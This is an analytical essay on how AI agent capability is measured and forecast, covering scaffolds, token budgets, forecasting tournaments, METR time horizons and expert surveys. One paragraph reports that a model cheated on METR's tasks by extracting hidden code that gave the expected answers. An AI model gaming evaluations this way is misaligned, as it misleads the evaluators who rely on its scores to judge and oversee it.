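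The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, averaged 30.5%, and showed no statistically significant upward trend. Some early releases did better than later ones, and the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Releases with many new features tended to solve more tasks, but changes to how the software communicates with the model, or to what it keeps in the prompt, often made results worse. Every change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues identified as the cause of a decline had passed the project's automatic checks, which test whether the code runs correctly but not how well the agent does its job.

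The experiment covered one product over a limited period, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a slow improvement of a few points. The developers may also have tuned later releases for newer models than the one tested, and they add features that a bug-fixing test doesn't measure. Still, the result counts against the assumption that engineering effort automatically improves ability. The five projects of this kind that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed put out between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, but in this experiment the new releases produced no measurable gain in bugs fixed.

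### Larger running budgets

Scaffolds often stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that limit while keeping the models the same. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that the amount of computing an agent can use on a task has a large effect on its measured capability on many benchmarks.

On the institute's cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. These horizons use an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. The agent solved about 8% of the tasks only when it had 10 million tokens or more. On two sets of software tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

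This seems to be because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one simulated network exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached at least 30 million tokens. A smaller limit would have made the models appear to lack the skill.

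Newer models also gain more from a larger token limit than older ones do, so the limit affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend line for cybersecurity horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every five months under the small limit would double about every three months under the large one.

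More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written, and help little where it gets little feedback.

One METR result seems to be evidence against this. METR had given Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens but worried that Claude Code might need more, so it repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed. But if an hour-long task uses millions of tokens, 8 million may already have been enough for most of the tasks that Opus 4.5 could do at all. Raising the limit only helps if the model can make good use of the extra tokens, so a limit that was generous for one generation of models can be too small for the next.

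### Forecasting systems and months of progress

AI systems that forecast world events are an unusual case because people have expressed the gain from scaffolding as time, namely how many months it would take for an ordinary model without the scaffold to catch up. Like the compute-equivalent gain, this measure is meant to convert points on a test into something easier to picture.

A forecasting scaffold mostly does research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander, describes asking one such system whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human expert said 5 to 10%.

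The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that include both elaborate systems and deliberately simple ones. Its own simple bots search the news, put the results into a prompt of about 30 lines, forecast five times and combine the answers. Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, or about 8 points on its scale at their rate of about 0.9 points a month.

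That conversion depends heavily on the rate of progress. If the true rate were 0.6 points a month, the same 8 points would equal more than 13 months of progress, and at 1.2 points a month they would equal less than 7. A scaffold's value in months can therefore fall when models improve faster, even if it still adds the same number of points.

A later post on Astral Codex Ten put ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised systems, without showing a calculation. The shorter gap might mean that scaffolds now add less, or equally that they still add 8 points while models gain 1.3 points a month instead of 0.9. In July, by contrast, several people in the field had told Alexander that nine months was too low. I treat both estimates as rough because neither has a margin of error.

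The tournament rankings are some evidence that scaffolds became more useful during 2025. The best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of that year, 14th of 134 in the autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. After the autumn tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone is using frontier models. However, the last two rankings are both just inside the top 11% of the field, so the change happened before the autumn and then stopped.

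The plain bots also used older models. The best one in spring 2026 ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4. Metaculus checked 33 features of the bots in that survey, including the number of research sources, the number of model calls and whether the bot criticised its own forecasts. None had a statistically significant link with the score after correction for the number of features tested. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest link. Good scaffolds may help through details a survey can't capture, but nobody has yet identified which parts improve the score.

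Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals' probability. A score of 0 is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

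| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer 2026, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. In a separate public contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

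These results don't isolate the effect of scaffolds, because the bot makers replaced their models and rewrote their software at the same time.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, looks better suited to separating the two. It has a Baseline ranking for plain models and a Tournament ranking for systems that can use any tools or extra training. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081. Extending the trend in a straight line, they projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

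The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 there was no longer a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several Tournament entries. The leading entry, from the company Cassi, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it, has several models forecast, and then uses another model to combine their reasoning. Parity came roughly four months earlier than the central projection, well within the projection's interval.

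The difference between the two rankings still doesn't isolate the effect of scaffolding, because Tournament systems receive current market forecasts and Baseline models don't. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, so a system can look far better than its Baseline counterpart without being better at forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, a plain model entered in the Tournament, mostly copied the market forecast, matching it exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

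Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the institute never dealt with this copying problem, and that many of the market questions, such as whether a month will be the warmest on record, can be answered with little more than a database. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the copying is documented. The institute also says that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so newer systems have never been tested against them on the same questions, and the comparison is a statistical extrapolation.

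### Why the results conflict

The strength of the scaffold used for comparison is probably the main reason these results differ, since a new scaffold can only fix problems that the old one leaves. METR compared each commercial product with whichever of METR's own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better, based on preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Starace's simple loop was a standard example that nobody had adjusted for any of the five models. Similarly, the 33% and 62.2% that Starace cites for one Claude model on SWE-bench Verified come from deliberately low and high effort.

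The baseline has also improved over time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compared the best publicly known scaffolds with a simple ReAct agent on SWE-bench. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the gap has since narrowed. One possible explanation is that newer models can do what previously required a better scaffold. But AISI warns that scores near the top of the test leave less room for a difference, and that scaffold developers may need time to catch up with new models.

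The kind of task matters even when the model and the two scaffolds stay the same. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 284 software tasks other than bug fixing, using both the scaffold made by each model's developer and a minimal one that offers only a command line.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | Minimal scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 38.0% | 5.5 |
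| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.9% | 38.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 31.8% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 23.7% | 1.5 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a single difference could be mostly noise, but all four differences go the same way. The effects are larger for some types of task than the averages suggest. Opus 4.7 scored 10 points higher in Claude Code at reorganising existing code and almost 5 points lower at writing tests. A benchmark could therefore show Claude Code improving or worsening performance, depending on its mix of tasks.

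A command line already lets a model read files, edit them and run programs, which covers most of what a coding task requires. That may be why elaborate coding scaffolds add so little beyond it. Forecasting, by contrast, depends on recent news, which a model can't get without a search tool. Something else may limit performance on AI research tasks. Managing parallel experiments had seemed to be the agents' greatest weakness in *ResearchGym* (2026), but giving them a better way to do it had only marginal effects.

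Token budgets explain some but not all of the disagreement. If one scaffold needs many times more tokens than another, as in Vats and Golev's experiment, a tight limit will make it fail tasks it could have finished, while its score under a loose limit won't reflect the extra tokens it used. Token limits can't explain the 28-point difference Starace found, since the scaffolds that scored higher with Opus made fewer tool calls. They could easily explain differences between research groups that set different limits, and AISI's results suggest that these differences will grow as models take on longer tasks.

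Finally, developers may train a model to work in their own scaffold. Part of the gain that appears to come from the scaffold then comes from the model, and it disappears when another model is used in the same scaffold. Tool use differs a great deal between products. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made 92% of its edits with the scaffold's built-in editing tools, compared with 31% for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

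METR's Codex test used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI tuned for coding. METR thought it plausible that the tuned version would be much better at using Codex, but doubted that switching to it would more than double the time horizon. Even a gain somewhat smaller than that would be large compared with most scaffold effects in coding, and a comparison that holds the model fixed would miss it because it comes from changing the model.

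## Extrapolating benchmark and time-horizon trends

Testing the same model with different software shows what the software adds today. To predict what whole systems will do next year, forecasters usually plot past results against time and extend the line. Their forecasts depend a good deal on the scale of the plot.

### Why straight lines through percentages go wrong

Suppose one agent's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% and another's from 10% to 12%. Both gain two points, but the first agent now solves twice as many tasks as before, while the second solves only a fifth more. The first gain is larger in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of tasks an agent solves.

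| Change in score | Gain in points | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 1 to 49 | 1 to 24 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 4 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 7.3 | 0.20 |

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and about three and a half times as big as going from 10% to 12%. The scale is also symmetrical, so halving the failure rate from 4% to 2% counts as much as doubling the success rate from 2% to 4%.

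If an agent's log-odds of success rise steadily, its percentage score follows an S-curve. At log-odds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the scores are about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, so equal steps in log-odds produce gains of about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points. A forecaster who saw only the first gain and extended it in percentages would predict a next score of 22% instead of 50%. Some apparent jumps in AI ability may be just steady progress through the steep part of such a curve.

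### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) used this curve in a two-step method to forecast how well agents would do on three benchmarks.

The first step relates a model's release date to its general ability, as measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Elo ratings come from chess. A lead of 100 points means that people should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time. Pimpale and colleagues took only the models that had set a new record when they came out, and fitted a straight line:

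Elo = *c* × date + *d*

The second step relates Elo to the benchmark score with an S-curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of the score = *e* × Elo + *f*

Here they used every model with a score, including weak ones, because they expected the best models to follow the same relationship as the rest. To forecast January 2026, they read the expected Elo off the line and then used the curve to convert it to an expected score.

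Substituting the first equation into the second makes the log-odds of the score a linear function of the date. Fitting scores directly to dates would produce a curve of the same shape, but using Elo as an intermediate step draws on more data. Few record-setting models have a score on any particular agent benchmark, whereas almost all have an Elo rating, and the weaker models help to determine the second curve.

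Pimpale and colleagues checked this by backtesting, which means "forecasting" results that are already known. They used 38 models and six older tests, mostly exams. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, fitted the method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They compared six ways of predicting the score, each starting from either the release date or the training compute. Some first estimated a model's Elo rating, and others first estimated a single number that summarises its results on other benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models in percentage points, calculated so that large misses count more.

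| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the summary of other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that forecasts from release date through Elo, although it came second in the backtest, because companies rarely publish training compute any more and many frontier models lack the scores needed for the benchmark summary. The backtest gives limited support to a forecast almost a year ahead. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and the researchers acknowledged having little evidence about longer ones.

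To forecast agent performance, the researchers also had to choose a scaffold. They chose one that gave the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. Top scaffolds typically use more compute per task and have prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again.

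They therefore made two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards. They expected SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation. In these forecasts, good scaffolding was equivalent to nearly two years of progress in models. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the gap was only about six months, probably because far fewer people had worked on raising Cybench scores.

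### How the January 2026 forecasts did

Epoch AI collected the best scores at the end of 2025 to settle a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, and the same scores can be used to check these forecasts. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems. An agent scores 0 if its solution performs as well as the code it started with, and 1 if it performs as well as a human expert's solution.

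| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The results are the best published scores from any scaffold, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the right comparison. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was 6 percentage points too high (0.46 in log-odds), and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low (0.85 in log-odds). The paper's introduction gives low- and high-elicitation forecasts of 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified, which would make that miss slightly smaller. A fair test of the low-elicitation forecasts would require running a late-2025 model in the original simple scaffold.

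RE-Bench is harder to judge because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. The forecast was still too low, since Gemini would have averaged 0.81 over all seven even if it had scored 0 on the other two. However, the forecast assumed light elicitation, and the agent that scored 1.13 may have been better tuned.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents would reach a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached it about a year before the central date, but within the interval. The interval's width fairly reflects the uncertainty, but at nearly eight years it was also very likely to contain the result.

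The forecasters had warned that their predictions might be too low, because almost all their data came from models that had improved through larger training runs, before reasoning models such as o1 began using much more computing power on each answer. Scores on Cybench and RE-Bench did exceed the forecasts. Better scaffolds may also explain part of the Cybench miss, since that forecast relied on leaderboard entries from when few people had tried hard to raise scores.

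The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, was too high. One possible reason is that the fitted curve levels off at 100%, while some of the benchmark's problems are faulty. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and found that 87% had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. A lower ceiling would have reduced the forecast, but Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems could have limited the best model to about 81%.

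### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can complete, so it isn't capped at 100% as a benchmark score is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them largely the same instructions as the agents, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

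Each agent then attempts every task six times. METR looks for successes obtained by cheating and rescores those it finds as failures. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = *s* × log₂(*H*/*t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *s* is the drop in log-odds of success each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *H*, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%.

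GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, according to METR. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 at the 80% horizon to 0 at the 50% horizon, which is 2.4 doublings longer, so *s*, the drop per doubling, is about 0.58. An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are about −1.05, or a 26% chance of success.

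A 50% success rate at two hours is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours is how long people take, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date and fits a straight line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than linear growth, and also better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR didn't try to forecast a levelling-off, because the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling,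 so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling a lot.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people and that its tasks are unlike real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR agrees about the tasks, and says its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. These objections affect the horizon estimates more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice what it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error varied with task length, which is quite possible because METR has to estimate the longest times.

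METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed in length.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

When Cotra made her forecasts in January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. With a horizon of *H*₀ now and a doubling time of *D* months, the horizon after *m* months is

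*H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*)

Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, about 13 months before the end of 2026. If its 5-hour time horizon doubles every seven months, the forecast for the end of 2026 is 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours. If it doubles every four months, the forecast is 5 × 2^(13/4), or about 48 hours. Both doubling times are plausible readings of the same chart, yet the forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6.

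Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 5.7 months, which falls between those of the two trends. Her 20th and 80th percentile forecasts, 15 and 40 hours, imply doubling times of 8.2 and 4.3 months respectively. Continuing the four-month trend would give a time horizon above her 80th percentile.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who had since joined METR, wrote that her month-old forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, assuming it could be measured.

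The measurement alone hardly required such a large revision. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so its time horizon would have been 6.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 7.7 hours with a four-month one. Both are inside the interval. If 12 hours was correct, the same doubling times would have led to about 35 and 80 hours by the end of the year, nearly 11 months later. Passing 100 hours would have required doubling about every three and a half months.

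Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally and gave other reasons. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that she said would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which are very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

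### Running out of hard tasks

METR can find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50% only if the agent fails enough of the long tasks. When the agent solves most of them, there are too few failures to put a tight upper limit on the estimate. This is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the longest time horizon its task set could measure. It calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent on that task. The horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some tasks that seemed faulty. No real agent of that period could have matched the imaginary agent, because it gets the luckiest result on every task.

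In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But the set soon had too few long tasks, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to estimate. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its testing on five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

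METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The measurements cover much longer tasks and some that require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

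If a working week means 40 hours, that result is at Cotra's original 80th percentile and well short of her revised 100 hours. It can't confirm or rule out either forecast, because the task set has changed and the year isn't over. At the reported rate, the horizon would double again in less than four months. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, so the figure in hours is less reliable than the early ones, even if the new set can measure longer horizons.

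Tasks that require judgment gave different results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few judgment tasks to work out a doubling time.

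### Did progress speed up after 2024?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons for several leading models. The last column of the table shows the doubling time that each result implies relative to the previous one.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
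| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

(GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR recalculated it with the larger task set.)

The doubling times fall, but the last one depends almost entirely on the true horizon of Opus 4.6, which is uncertain. If it was 6 hours, the final doubling took six months, but if it was 24 hours, each doubling took two months. Both horizons are well within METR's interval. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

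Two growth rates take time to become distinguishable. After six months, a trend that doubles every four months is only 1.6 times as high as one that starts at the same point and doubles every seven. After a year, it is 2.4 times as high. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, or roughly a factor of 2.2 either way. The two trends would take about ten months to differ by that much. METR found that the result, which came more than a year after the possible change in trend in 2024, fell between the two predictions and was statistically compatible with both.

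Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which tends to move every model's horizon in the same direction. But the choice can still matter. Removing seven tasks that seemed faulty raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting its cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. At a seven-month doubling time, the first change equals about two and a half months of progress and the second about three and a half.

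Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

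According to the dates in Lee's list, models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling every 6.3 months. The faster growth came afterwards, on the harder tasks. The easy stretch could have created a false acceleration if models had crossed it when the trend seemed to change. Because they crossed most of it earlier, the acceleration may have been larger in terms of difficulty than METR's chart suggests.

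METR's November 2026 update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. The faster pace has now continued for about two years and on a new set of tasks, so chance is a much weaker explanation for it. The faster trend is probably real for software and research tasks whose answers a program can check.

METR also has evidence from inside Anthropic of a further acceleration since October 2025. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by their main estimate, Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed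 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considered that share very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like an acceleration. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters for forecasting because a single jump and a faster trend look the same at first but lead to very different forecasts a year later.

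### The same trend on real research work

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is growing. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, Naam put the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 and 16 minutes respectively. Faisal reports that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher.

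OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but in log-odds the gain on the longer tasks was larger, at 1.28 compared with 1.05.

A rough fit of METR's type of curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the data, so these numbers are very approximate.

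Naam and METR could both be right. Agents at OpenAI improved quickly on long tasks they had usually failed but remained unreliable on short ones, so the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons had grown at similar rates. A forecaster who assumes that reliability on real work will follow the 50% trend may therefore expect too much, even if that trend continues.

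## Forecasting contests and expert surveys

Contest organisers and survey researchers have asked people what they expect, rather than extending a line through past results, which takes few judgments beyond the choice of scale. Since 2016 they have collected thousands of predictions for specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare many of the predictions with what happened.

### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

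In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt had superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind predict the best scores that models would reach by June 2022 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and MATH, the set of contest problems. Planned Obsolescence gives the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

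In log-odds, the forecasters expected about half of models' actual progress on MMLU and about a quarter of it on MATH. Both results surprised them, because they had considered a score of 68% on MMLU very unlikely and anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, and he believed that most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still.

A trend line wouldn't have helped much with MATH, because the benchmark was only months old and its creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. The 50% score came from Google's fine-tuned model Minerva, with majority voting over many answers. The forecasters had missed the effects of two post-training enhancements, fine-tuning and majority voting, as well as the effect of a larger model.

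Steinhardt's own forecasts a year later were much better, and both results fell near the middle of his distributions. But by then he had seen how badly the first round had gone, and one person's two forecasts can't show that researchers in general had improved.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger contest, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

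By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students.

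| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. But better language models caused all four, so those figures exaggerate the error. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which gives upper limits of 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even so, the superforecasters did badly. The experts' probabilities were also too low, but three of the four were above 20%, and events with such probabilities happen often.

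The experts may have done better on AI because they expected more technological progress in general, rather than because they understood AI better. On green technology, the institute found that both groups had been too optimistic, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

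Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour mechanical rules, so the comparison is weaker evidence about fast-moving AI benchmarks than it first seems.

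### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. AI Digest recruited them mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

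The table gives the median forecasts for the end of 2025. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
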